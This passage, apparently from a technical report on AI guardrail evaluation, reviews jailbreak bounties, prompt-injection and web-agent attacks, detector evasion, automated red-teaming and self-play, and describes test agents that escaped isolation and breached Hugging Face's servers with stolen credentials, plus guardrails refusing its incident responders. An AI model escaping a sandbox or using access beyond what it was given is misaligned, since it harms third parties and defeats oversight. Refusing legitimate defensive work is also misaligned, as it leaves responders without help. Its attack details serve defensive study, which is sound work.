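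Pooling the three later designs, which all use exchange classifiers, gives somewhat better evidence that these classifiers help. Together, the three designs had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first design, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 4.5%. The real uncertainty is larger than these calculations show, because weaknesses aren't independent. Someone who finds one jailbreak can often find a second by varying it.

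The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their grading criteria. It also raised the top bounty to $35,000 and shifted more of the reward towards universal attacks. Most of these changes should have made the attackers more effective, so the later designs may be better than they look from their counts. But the new questions could have been harder to get answered.

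The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. In the final campaign, participants sent about 114 queries per hour of estimated work, so some probably used scripts. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude those who used the free access for something else. This rule would also exclude an attacker whose queries were rarely refused.

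The hours that attackers reported show no clear trend. Four jailbreaks of the first design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and these took 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. The serious weaknesses in the cascade took 33 hours on average to find, and the only one in the final system took 30.

Test results for the cascade of text classifiers also depended greatly on who attacked it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the same system, as mentioned earlier, but these aren't among the five weaknesses in the table.

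### Why the two sets of results look so different

An attacker in the first study typically needed a few dozen queries to succeed, while attackers found one serious weakness per 53,000 queries in the weakest of Anthropic's designs. Part of this difference comes from how each team counted successes. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as lost if any attacker succeeded in it, and by that standard attackers beat all four of Anthropic's designs. Anthropic divided successes by all queries, including many thousands from people who never came close to succeeding.

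The attackers' goals were also very different. An injection had to cause only one unwanted action, such as sending an email. In Anthropic's tests, an attack revealed a serious weakness only if it produced detailed answers to at least six difficult questions and kept the model useful throughout.

How much a better text classifier would help probably depends a great deal on the domain. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent differ from nearly everything that ordinary users ask for, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. An injected request to send an email may be worded exactly like a legitimate one, so a better classifier would help much less there.

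The detectors also differed greatly in size and training data. Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, while Anthropic fine-tuned its main text classifiers from Claude Haiku, a much larger general-purpose language model, using examples generated for a narrow policy. The small filters had learned mostly from collections of known attacks, which makes them less likely to recognise new ones.

The search program in the first study had an advantage because it could detect when a filter's confidence fell slightly and use this to improve an attack that was still failing. Anthropic's participants apparently saw only the guarded model's replies. However, the human competitors in the first study also worked without the filters' scores and still won every challenge, so feedback can't fully explain why the attackers in that study did better.

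The difference in budgets, by contrast, should have made Anthropic's systems look weaker. The search stopped after 800 queries per goal, whereas Anthropic's participants sent hundreds of thousands of queries and could earn tens of thousands of dollars.

The most relevant evidence for an operator therefore comes from systems like its own. A company that puts a small injection filter in front of an email assistant should expect results like those of the first study. The second set of results is more relevant to a developer that uses large classifiers to guard a narrow subject. However, in February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so counts from bounty programmes may underestimate what a well-equipped attacker can do.

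### Measuring hours and money

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before and after release, often reports how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for certain kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

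In more recent tests, breaking the safeguards still took hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a 2026 *New York Times* article, reports that the institute's testers got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours, which may refer to the same test. Six hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user but not for a criminal group, although the group may not have experts as good as the institute's.

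These times apply only to the subjects tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team says that companies have made models much more robust for a small set of dangerous requests, while jailbreaks for other requests may take about 10 minutes. He adds that jailbreaking the latest models from different companies can take from 30 minutes to five hours. An operator who relies on a model's reputation for resisting questions about biology might therefore get much less protection against fraud or harassment.

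In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tests four leading models under identical conditions and estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differ more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000.

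This is consistent with the institute's finding that every system it tested was vulnerable, because a better attack or a larger budget might still have broken the two strongest models. A price also fits the earlier comparison between an attacker's costs and gains, and it lets an operator see how much protection a change has added. But it goes out of date as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak.

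### Tests of detectors that read activations

Detectors that read a model's activations have also shown promising results and then faced adaptive attacks. One of them, JBShield, checks the activations for two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack specifically for this detector and succeeded in 46% of attempts on average. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but it also lets an attacker avoid detection by suppressing only one.

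Derya and Sunar then built a detector that compares activations across several layers with those of ordinary prompts. It separated their first attack from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. A new attack, which they designed with full knowledge of this detector, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The second test is much more informative, because the first attack was aimed at a different detector.

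In a similar study, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set existing detectors to flag 5% of harmless prompts and attacked each with full knowledge of its design. The attacks on one detector, HiddenDetect, both jailbroke the model and escaped detection in 78% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, another open model. The team's own detector still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna.

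The study calculates the combined success rate as

$$\text{share that succeeds and escapes} = \text{ASR} \times (1 - \text{TPR}),$$

where ASR is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer and TPR is the share that the detector catches. This assumes that fooling the model and fooling the detector are independent, which they may not be, so it would be safer to count the attacks that do both.

In both studies, the people who built the new detector also ran the attacks on it. They know its weaknesses better than anyone, but may stop looking for new ones sooner than a competitor would. The results are promising, but outsiders still need to confirm them.

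### Tests on web agents

Attackers can also target web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that use pop-ups on web pages. Earlier tests often used pop-ups that stated the malicious task. In the new benchmark, the pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, and the harmful destination behind its button isn't visible on the screen.

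The benchmark covers agents that see only a screenshot and agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. For each defence, an attacker model received a description of how the defence works, but not its weights, and could test at most ten versions of a page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as entering a password, before the defence intervened.

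The adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average for both kinds of agent, but a new type of fixed attack was enough to expose most of the weaknesses. The benchmark's fixed pages had already succeeded in about 78% of runs for agents that see only screenshots and 81% for the others. Most of the defences failed when the pop-ups looked ordinary, although several of them had reduced the success rate to nearly zero against older pop-ups with openly malicious instructions.

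Adaptation mattered most for the defences that had seemed to work:

| Defence and agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-context examples, screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard had stopped the fixed pages mostly because their plain borders made the screenshots look unusually simple. Those borders had nothing to do with the threat, and the attacker could change them. Without the adaptive test, SnapGuard would have looked like the best defence by a wide margin.

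Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing detector on their attack pages. It then stopped all the fixed attacks, but it raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The team doesn't report a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so its perfect detection rate may not hold against one.

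The agents in the main tests ran on a model with only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might ignore more of the pop-ups. But the same attacks, unchanged, succeeded in 84–95% of runs on average against two other models. An attacker could therefore practise on a freely available agent before attacking a commercial one.

### When the automatic grader is wrong

Adaptive tests produce too many attempts for people to read, so testers usually use a program or a language model to judge which attacks succeeded. The attacker can then score well by breaking the guardrail or by fooling the grader, and an optimisation program may do either because both raise its score.

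In one version of Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, the attacker had to make the model produce a chosen phrase. The attacking program learned to repeat the phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This got a high score but revealed little about the defence. Similarly, the most successful human attackers of Anthropic's 2025 prototype mostly exploited the grading.

Even a small error rate matters when there are many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one failed attack in 1,000, and a search makes 800 attempts that all fail. The chance of at least one false success is

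$$1 - 0.999^{800} \approx 55\%.$$

If the grader marks one failed attack in 100 as a success, a long search will almost certainly produce a false success. The search may also keep returning to the same mistake, because each false success counts as evidence that the approach works.

Grading can also undercount successful attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on old jailbreaks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point. They note that this may underestimate the attack success rate, presumably because a user might have seen something harmful before the flag. A grader that works from a list of expected facts can miss a dangerous answer that uses a different method.

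The most reliable graders check events instead of interpreting text. The web-agent benchmark uses page addresses and server records to determine whether the agent requested a file or granted a permission. This works for actions, but when the attacker wants information, someone has to judge whether the answer would help them. Even the automatic checks in the human competition sometimes failed, and the organisers needed human judges to settle appeals.

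### A procedure for testing a guardrail

Suppose a travel company has an assistant that reads customers' emails and can change their bookings. The company wants to test whether a stranger could use an email to change somebody else's booking.

1. Fix the claim before testing. For example: "A skilled outsider can't get the assistant to change another customer's booking within 40 hours of work, while the filter stops no more than one honest email in 2,000." The claim should name the versions of the model and filter, and the test should use the same thresholds as the live service. A filter that is stricter in the test than in use will look safer than it is.

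2. Decide what the attacker knows and sees. A realistic outsider can send emails and read the replies. The company should still tell the testers how the filter works, since its design may leak. If it can afford a second test, it could also give them the filter's scores. A large difference between the two results would mean that the company depends heavily on keeping those scores secret.

3. Fix the budget in hours, queries and money, and hire enough people for a failure to mean something. If $n$ independent testers all fail, the highest success probability $p$ that is still consistent with this result at the 95% level satisfies
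$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$
With ten testers, $p$ is about 26%. One more tester of the same skill could therefore still have a one in four chance of success, even after 400 hours of failed attacks.

4. Attack the assistant without the filter first. If the attacks fail there, they can't show what the filter contributes. The testers should improve them until they work, or conclude that the model itself is already providing the protection.

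5. Develop new attacks for each defence. The testers should begin with the attacks that worked on the unprotected assistant, observe which ones the filter stops, and change those. They should use both people and automated search, with several independent runs, and include at least some people who didn't build the filter. A whole new search is necessary after every significant change to the defence. The choice of attack strategy can decide the outcome, and a case study that the AI Security Institute published in November 2026 warns that it can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

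6. Check the grader by hand. Here the booking database can show whether a change really happened. Someone should still examine every reported success, as well as a random sample of failures and the near misses. If the testers find a flaw in the grader, they need to correct it and regrade the earlier attempts, including those from the unprotected assistant.

7. Report effort along with success. The report should give the share of goals reached after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, and the hours and money spent on each successful attack. It should also include the attempts that failed, the number of testers, and the share of honest emails that the filter stopped. "Two of ten testers succeeded, after 11 and 31 hours" is much more useful than "the filter blocked 99.8% of attacks", because the company can compare those hours with what a fraudulent booking change is worth.

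## Using AI attackers to keep the defence current

A test measures how hard a guardrail was to break at the time. Attackers keep looking for ways past it afterwards, so defenders have to keep looking too, as Vassilev recommends. Human testers are slow and expensive, so operators increasingly use AI for much of this work.

### The loop

An AI attacker writes new attacks and tries them on the current system, and a grader checks which ones broke the policy. The operator adds the confirmed failures to the training data and retrains the detector. The new detector goes live only if it passes a release gate that compares it with the old one.

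*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a careful version of this loop for a guard that judges an agent's tool calls. In each round, the attacker writes requests using a stored list of strategies. The system runs the resulting calls in isolated environments and drops any case that its verifier can't judge. It mixes the remaining cases with examples saved from earlier rounds and fine-tunes the guard on equal numbers of allowed and forbidden ones. The system adds a new strategy to the list only after it passes a check in the training environments, and the test cases influence neither the guard nor the list.

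These precautions matter because retraining can easily make a guard worse. It may forget old attacks if it trains only on new ones, or learn to block nearly everything if it trains mostly on forbidden cases.

The grader is a weak point. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual checks on LLM judges don't show how well the judges work in red-teaming, because attacks distort the answers and different models write in different styles. A grading mistake makes a one-off test less accurate, but in a loop that retrains the detector, it also ends up in the training data. If the grader marks harmless answers as harmful, the next detector will learn to block them.

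The release gate has to count wrongful refusals as well as missed attacks. Suppose the current detector misses 40% of a new kind of attack and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. After retraining, it misses 5% but refuses 0.12%. Some of this gain may come from refusing more traffic overall. For a fair comparison, the operator should raise the new detector's threshold until it also refuses 0.05%, then count the missed attacks again, both new and old. This gate would have rejected the retrained web-agent detector described earlier, which flagged too many harmless pop-ups.

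### Retraining from a few observed attacks

In the simplest form of the loop, developers wait for real attackers to find a hole. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and, when one appears, quickly block the whole class of attacks it belongs to, instead of aiming for a filter that nobody can break.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six known jailbreak strategies against three models, each behind a Llama Guard 2 input filter. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the filter on these imitations and on harmless chats. The attack success rate, counted over attempts, fell by 99.6% for new attacks with the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants that the defender had not seen. Refusals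 of harmless chats rose only slightly.

The study also tested pattern rules that a language model wrote from the same examples. These rules also worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the variants. Writing more imitations greatly improved the fine-tuned filter, while using a more capable model to write them helped less.

The experiment probably overstates how long such a fix would last, because the researchers chose the variants in advance and nobody attacked the retrained filter. It also assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. If an attacker gets an answer and keeps quiet, the operator gets an example to train on only if something in the logs looks wrong.

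Later systems try to find these quiet failures. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail that looks for its own mistakes in live traffic, with little human confirmation, and retrains on them. It also explains why some alternatives fall short. A store of past attacks can't help against a new attack until someone has encountered it, and it generalises poorly to variants. A detector that retrains only when traffic looks unusual can miss harmful requests that look ordinary.

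*What Victims Take Away* (2026) also provides some evidence on what happens when attackers can respond to a fix. It follows players who attack one another's defences with prompt injections. After a breach, later attacks from the same family succeeded 52% of the time until the target changed its defence and 22% of the time afterwards. When the target changed nothing, the rate was 55%. Against other defenders, the same families succeeded 25% of the time before the change and 26% after it, so the attackers had not simply become worse.

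The fixes therefore seem to have worked, but 22% is close to the rate against the other defenders. A typical fix removed an unusually serious weakness and left the target about as vulnerable as an average defender.

Automatic retraining also gives attackers a way to corrupt the detector, as it did with spam filters. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that tampering with 1% of the training data could make a retrained filter block a chosen kind of harmless request or let jailbreaks through. If that kind of request is rare, the overall refusal rate may hardly change, so the release gate should also check refusals by subject and format. Operators can also limit how many training examples come from any one account.

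### A trained attacker against a product

Developers can also look for vulnerabilities before outsiders find them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes doing this for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Before settling on an attack, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which shows how the agent would reason and act if it read the text. The attacker model then revises the draft and tries again.

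In one example, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on the newly discovered class of attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. All Atlas users had the new model by 22 December 2025. The company also feeds attacks it observes in the wild into the same loop. This loop mainly retrains the protected model, but the attacks it finds can also improve monitors and filters.

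The post is evidence that OpenAI runs such a loop, but it gives no success rates, so we can't tell from it how well the loop works. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

Seven months later, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) published the numbers for a larger version in *GPT-Red*. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. The attacker can edit one tool result or a few unimportant files that the target will read, and it has a limited number of practice queries. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out.

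In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found more working injections against GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, human attackers did better than the search program. But the two studies used different scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it at that price too, and cancel another customer's order.

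OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. In another test, attacks using text that imitated the model's own reasoning worked almost every time against GPT-5.1 but failed 95.9% of the time against GPT-5.6.

A low success rate for GPT-Red is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned its usual methods. Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping some attacks and whole kinds of task out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests, which were deliberately difficult. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, though their writers had developed them against older models. The evaluation still lacks a test in which skilled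 outsiders attack GPT-5.6 from scratch.

### Training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red trained against defenders that were learning at the same time. Researchers call this self-play when one model, or copies of it, plays both sides. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the contest as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

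Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's way of choosing a prompt $x$, and $\pi_D$ is the defender's way of choosing a response $y$. A reward model gives each exchange a score $r$ between −1 and 1, where a negative score means the response was harmful. The defender tries to maximize the average score, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt led to a response with a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, which is impossible at equilibrium.

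The proof is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. Nobody can check every prompt, so training may stop when the attacker has run out of ideas rather than when no harmful prompt is left. "Safe" also means only that the reward model gives a score of at least 0, so the proof doesn't cover the reward model's mistakes. *MAGIC* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to each individual prompt, including those that the attacker never sends:

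$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big]\quad\text{for every }x.$$

This states the goal more exactly but doesn't make it easier to reach, since the defender still learns mainly from the prompts it receives.

A defender in this game could easily learn to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues prevent this by making half of the starting requests harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious, and the defender loses points if it refuses them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) similarly rewards the defender for resisting attacks and for helping with harmless requests.

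The table shows how three of Liu and colleagues' models performed on three tests before and after self-play. The first test used a fixed set of jailbreaks. In the second, an attacker model kept refining a single message, and in the third, it spread the attack over a conversation.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Refined message | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 87% → 54% | 30% → 15% | 88% → 62% |
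| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86% → 49% | 31% → 19% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74% → 37% | 22% → 11% | 76% → 66% |

Training the largest model on a fixed set of attacks reduced the first figure only to about 51%, so training against a live attacker helped. But attacks over a whole conversation still succeeded most of the time, probably because each side sent only one message in the training game.

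The same approach works for a separate guard. In *DARWIN* (2026), the attacker's list of strategies grew from 50 to 200 while the guard retrained. The success rate of attack families not used in training fell from 54% to 26%. The rate was 38% when the attacker kept inventing strategies but got no feedback from the current guard, and 49% when the attacker stayed the same. Both new strategies and feedback seem to help.

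### Why the contest may cycle or narrow

Each training step improves one side against the other side's current version, which doesn't guarantee overall progress. Suppose an attacker has two disguises, X and Y, and a small guard can be strict about only one of them without refusing too many honest users. An attack succeeds 10% of the time if the guard is strict about its disguise and 90% of the time if it isn't. When the guard is strict about X, the attacker switches to Y, and when the guard retrains to be strict about Y, the attacker goes back to X. The spam filters of Dalvi and colleagues went through the same kind of cycle.

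This game does have an equilibrium, but not one that retraining in turns will find. If the operator runs the X guard with probability $q$ and the Y guard otherwise, disguise X succeeds with probability

$$0.1q+0.9(1-q),$$

and disguise Y succeeds with probability $0.9q+0.1(1-q)$. The two are equal at $q=\tfrac12$, where every attack succeeds half the time. The operator can do better only with a guard that can recognise both disguises, or by adding another kind of protection.

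*FORK* (2026) updated an attacker and a guardrail in turn, four times each, then tested every attacker version against every guardrail version. The guardrail improved mostly in the early rounds. After that, the average attack success rate stayed between 33% and 38%, and the latest attacker wasn't always the strongest. One version did best against the early guardrails, and two others did best against the last two. This looks a little like cycling, but the test used only 65 cases from training, so a difference of 1.6 percentage points is about one case.

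The attacker can also narrow to a few tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Wallace and colleagues found that their attacker often narrowed even against a defender that learned, if it faced only one. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. A narrow attacker is dangerous for the operator because its success rate falls as the defender learns its main tactic, which makes the defender look safer than it is.

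Saving old attacks and old versions of both the attacker and the guard helps with both problems. The operator can then test each new guard against every earlier attacker and see whether it misses attacks that earlier guards caught. Wallace and colleagues ran this kind of check and found that later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender, so in that experiment the two sides weren't simply cycling through the same strategies. Criminals could also use the saved attackers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) recommends keeping such models and their attacks in controlled settings, for authorised testing only.

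### Judging a "near zero" claim

Security companies sometimes report that retraining has almost eliminated an attack. A typical example is *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, which Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, published on 10 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Discover Major Security Gaps in LLM Guardrails*. The group built a program that searches for short, ordinary-looking strings that make an LLM judge change its verdict. Unit 42 reports a 99% success rate and says retraining on the strings can reduce this to near zero.

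The post presents the strings as a way to get harmful content past a safety filter, but the research paper on the program, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), explicitly excludes harmful content and tests judges that mark answers, mostly to maths problems, as right or wrong. Its highest figures are for strings that replace the whole answer, and it counts a success if any string in a large set works. A real attacker needs the harmful text to stay in the answer. When Li and colleagues added the strings to a wrong solution instead of replacing it, the average success rate was 58% for the most vulnerable judge, Omni-Judge, and under 30% for the others.

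The claim about retraining depends on which strings the testers use afterwards. These are the results for Omni-Judge:

| Strings used in the test | Before retraining | After ordinary retraining | After balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training pool | 99% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Found with other families of model | 30% | 32% | 10% |
| 3,954 strings from a later search | not reported | 31% | 12% |

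Ordinary retraining gave perfect results on familiar strings but no protection against unfamiliar ones. Balanced retraining, which gave equal weight to nine kinds of string, did better with the same training pool, so the variety of the examples mattered more than their number.

Li and colleagues also reran their search on the retrained judges. It succeeded in none of 50 tests on Omni-Judge and none of 807 on a judge based on Qwen3. The Qwen3 result is encouraging, but the Omni-Judge result means little because a search aimed directly at that judge had found only 35 genuine strings even before retraining, and each worked on a single question.

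To support a claim of "near zero" for a safety filter, a test would need a new attacker that starts from scratch against the retrained judge and can use other methods. The attacker's harmful text would have to remain useful. The report would need to give the time and queries spent before and after retraining, and show that the retrained judge doesn't block more harmless text. If breaking the judge took an hour before retraining and a month afterwards, the retraining would have been worthwhile even if the attacker eventually succeeded.

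### Many tries and many accounts

Even a very good filter can fail against someone who keeps trying. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each try has a $p=1\%$ chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Banning the account after five tries cuts that chance to 5%, but an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 tries, which raises it back to 63%.

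A ban therefore forces the attacker to get new accounts to keep trying. At five tries per account, the attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. These cost only $40 in total if each account costs $2, but about $2,000 if each needs a verified identity that costs $100 to buy or fake. These prices are illustrative, but they show why identity checks and bans work much better together. The operator can also look for accounts that share a payment method, device or style of prompt, and ban them as a group.

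The operator can count only the tries it notices. If only one failed attack in five looks suspicious enough to count, a limit of five allows about 25 tries per account, and the chance of success on one account rises to 22%.

Real tries are not independent, and this can help either side. Some goals may be out of reach however often the attacker tries. If half the goals are impossible and each try at the others succeeds 2% of the time, the average success rate per try is still 1%, but the chance of success after 100 tries is only 43%. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker model which could build on its earlier tries succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate tries. An attacker keeps what it has learned after a ban, so its twentieth account is likely to be more dangerous than its first.

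Rate limits slow an attacker down but don't reduce the total number of tries. An attacker limited to ten suspicious tries a day needs ten days to make 100. If the operator notices the pattern and retrains the filter after a week, the attacker has made only 70 tries and may have to start over. An attacker with 20 accounts can make all 100 tries within a day, so the limit should apply to linked accounts combined.

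A bug bounty gives the operator examples that real attackers would keep secret, and the loop can retrain on them. Participants usually need an exemption from bans, so their results may make a live service look easier to break than it is. The one serious weakness in Anthropic's final system took about 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 queries at that campaign's average of 114 an hour. If the operator banned accounts after 100 suspicious queries, and every query looked suspicious, the same search would use up about 34 accounts.

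When an attack succeeds, the operator needs to find out who else has used it. Incident responders can search the logs for similar exchanges, restrict the accounts involved, block the attack with a temporary rule, and add it to the training data and the release gate's permanent tests. They should do this quickly, because the operator can no longer rely on the calculation above once a working jailbreak starts to spread.

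Account measures are much weaker against prompt injection, because the attacker may have no account with the service. The attacker can practise on a private copy of a similar agent and then put the finished text on a web page. If the text works on 1% of the agents that read it, and their failures are independent, it has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one of the first 100. The accounts running the hijacked agents belong to victims, so instead of banning them the operator has to block the page and limit what a hijacked agent can do.

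### Who gains as models improve

Better models help attackers. GPT-5.5, with no special training in red-teaming, wrote single prompt injections about as well as the human competitors, and did better when it could practise on its target. Anyone with a comparable model and a way around its refusals can therefore produce attacks of that quality in large numbers. In *DARWIN*, attackers from a late stage of training succeeded 84% of the time against an early guard, so a fixed filter may become nearly useless as attackers improve.

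Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and a developer also has advantages over outsiders. It can see the target's private reasoning, run far more practice attacks, and fix a hole before anyone else knows about it. GPT-Red's success rate has fallen steadily on newer models, which suggests that OpenAI has used these advantages to make its models safer, at least against this attacker. Larger models also gained more from Liu and colleagues' self-play. The average improvement on nine safety measures was 33% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 40% for 7 billion and 45% for 14 billion.

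Broader comparisons are harder to interpret. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier release. The smaller increase may not reflect progress, because the two releases used different systems, requests, attacks and graders. Some systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they didn't understand the disguised requests, and this protection may disappear as models get better at decoding them. Without an attack, the share of unsafe responses was lowest for violent crime, at 1.6%, but jailbreaks raised it to at least 14.8%.

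The evidence so far suggests that stronger models favour whoever can use them best, which for now is probably the largest developers. They can train their newest model as an attacker before outsiders have anything as capable. This lead is temporary, because outsiders eventually get equally strong models, which may get past a guard that stopped earlier attackers.

Smaller operators are in a worse position because their filter must use little computation on each message, while an attacker can use a lot to find one message that works. They can still run a modest version of the loop. Liu and colleagues' full method took about three and a half hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters, about the same as training it on fixed attacks. An operator that can't train an attacker could prompt a strong general model to attack its filter before each release, if the model's provider permits this,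 and pay for a more expensive detector only where a failure would do serious harm.

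## Letting legitimate users and defenders through

Making a filter stricter to keep up with attackers usually makes it refuse more legitimate requests. Most of these refusals are only a nuisance, but in July 2026 some hindered a company investigating a break-in.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack on the company grew out of an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and left out the classifiers that guard its public models to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though some used GPT-5.6 Sol.

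According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began exploiting a flaw on 8 July in the server that supplied them with software packages, which gave them internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used these along with flaws in the company's own systems to break into parts of its production infrastructure. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its servers.

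OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to agents persisting with tasks they couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Redwood Research, which took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation.

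Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading commercial models. The team had to send them real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers blocked the requests because their guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

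The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the logs left the company.

Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) made its role public and announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which relaxes the guardrails for vetted security professionals. But Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the refusals Hugging Face later described had come from Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work".

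The case is good evidence that guardrails can refuse a defender during an emergency, even a company as well known as Hugging Face. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because "a large part" is not a rate and one company's choice of models and wording may not be typical. The refusals may also have done little damage, since the team had a capable alternative and the hardware to run it, which a hospital in the same position might not have had.

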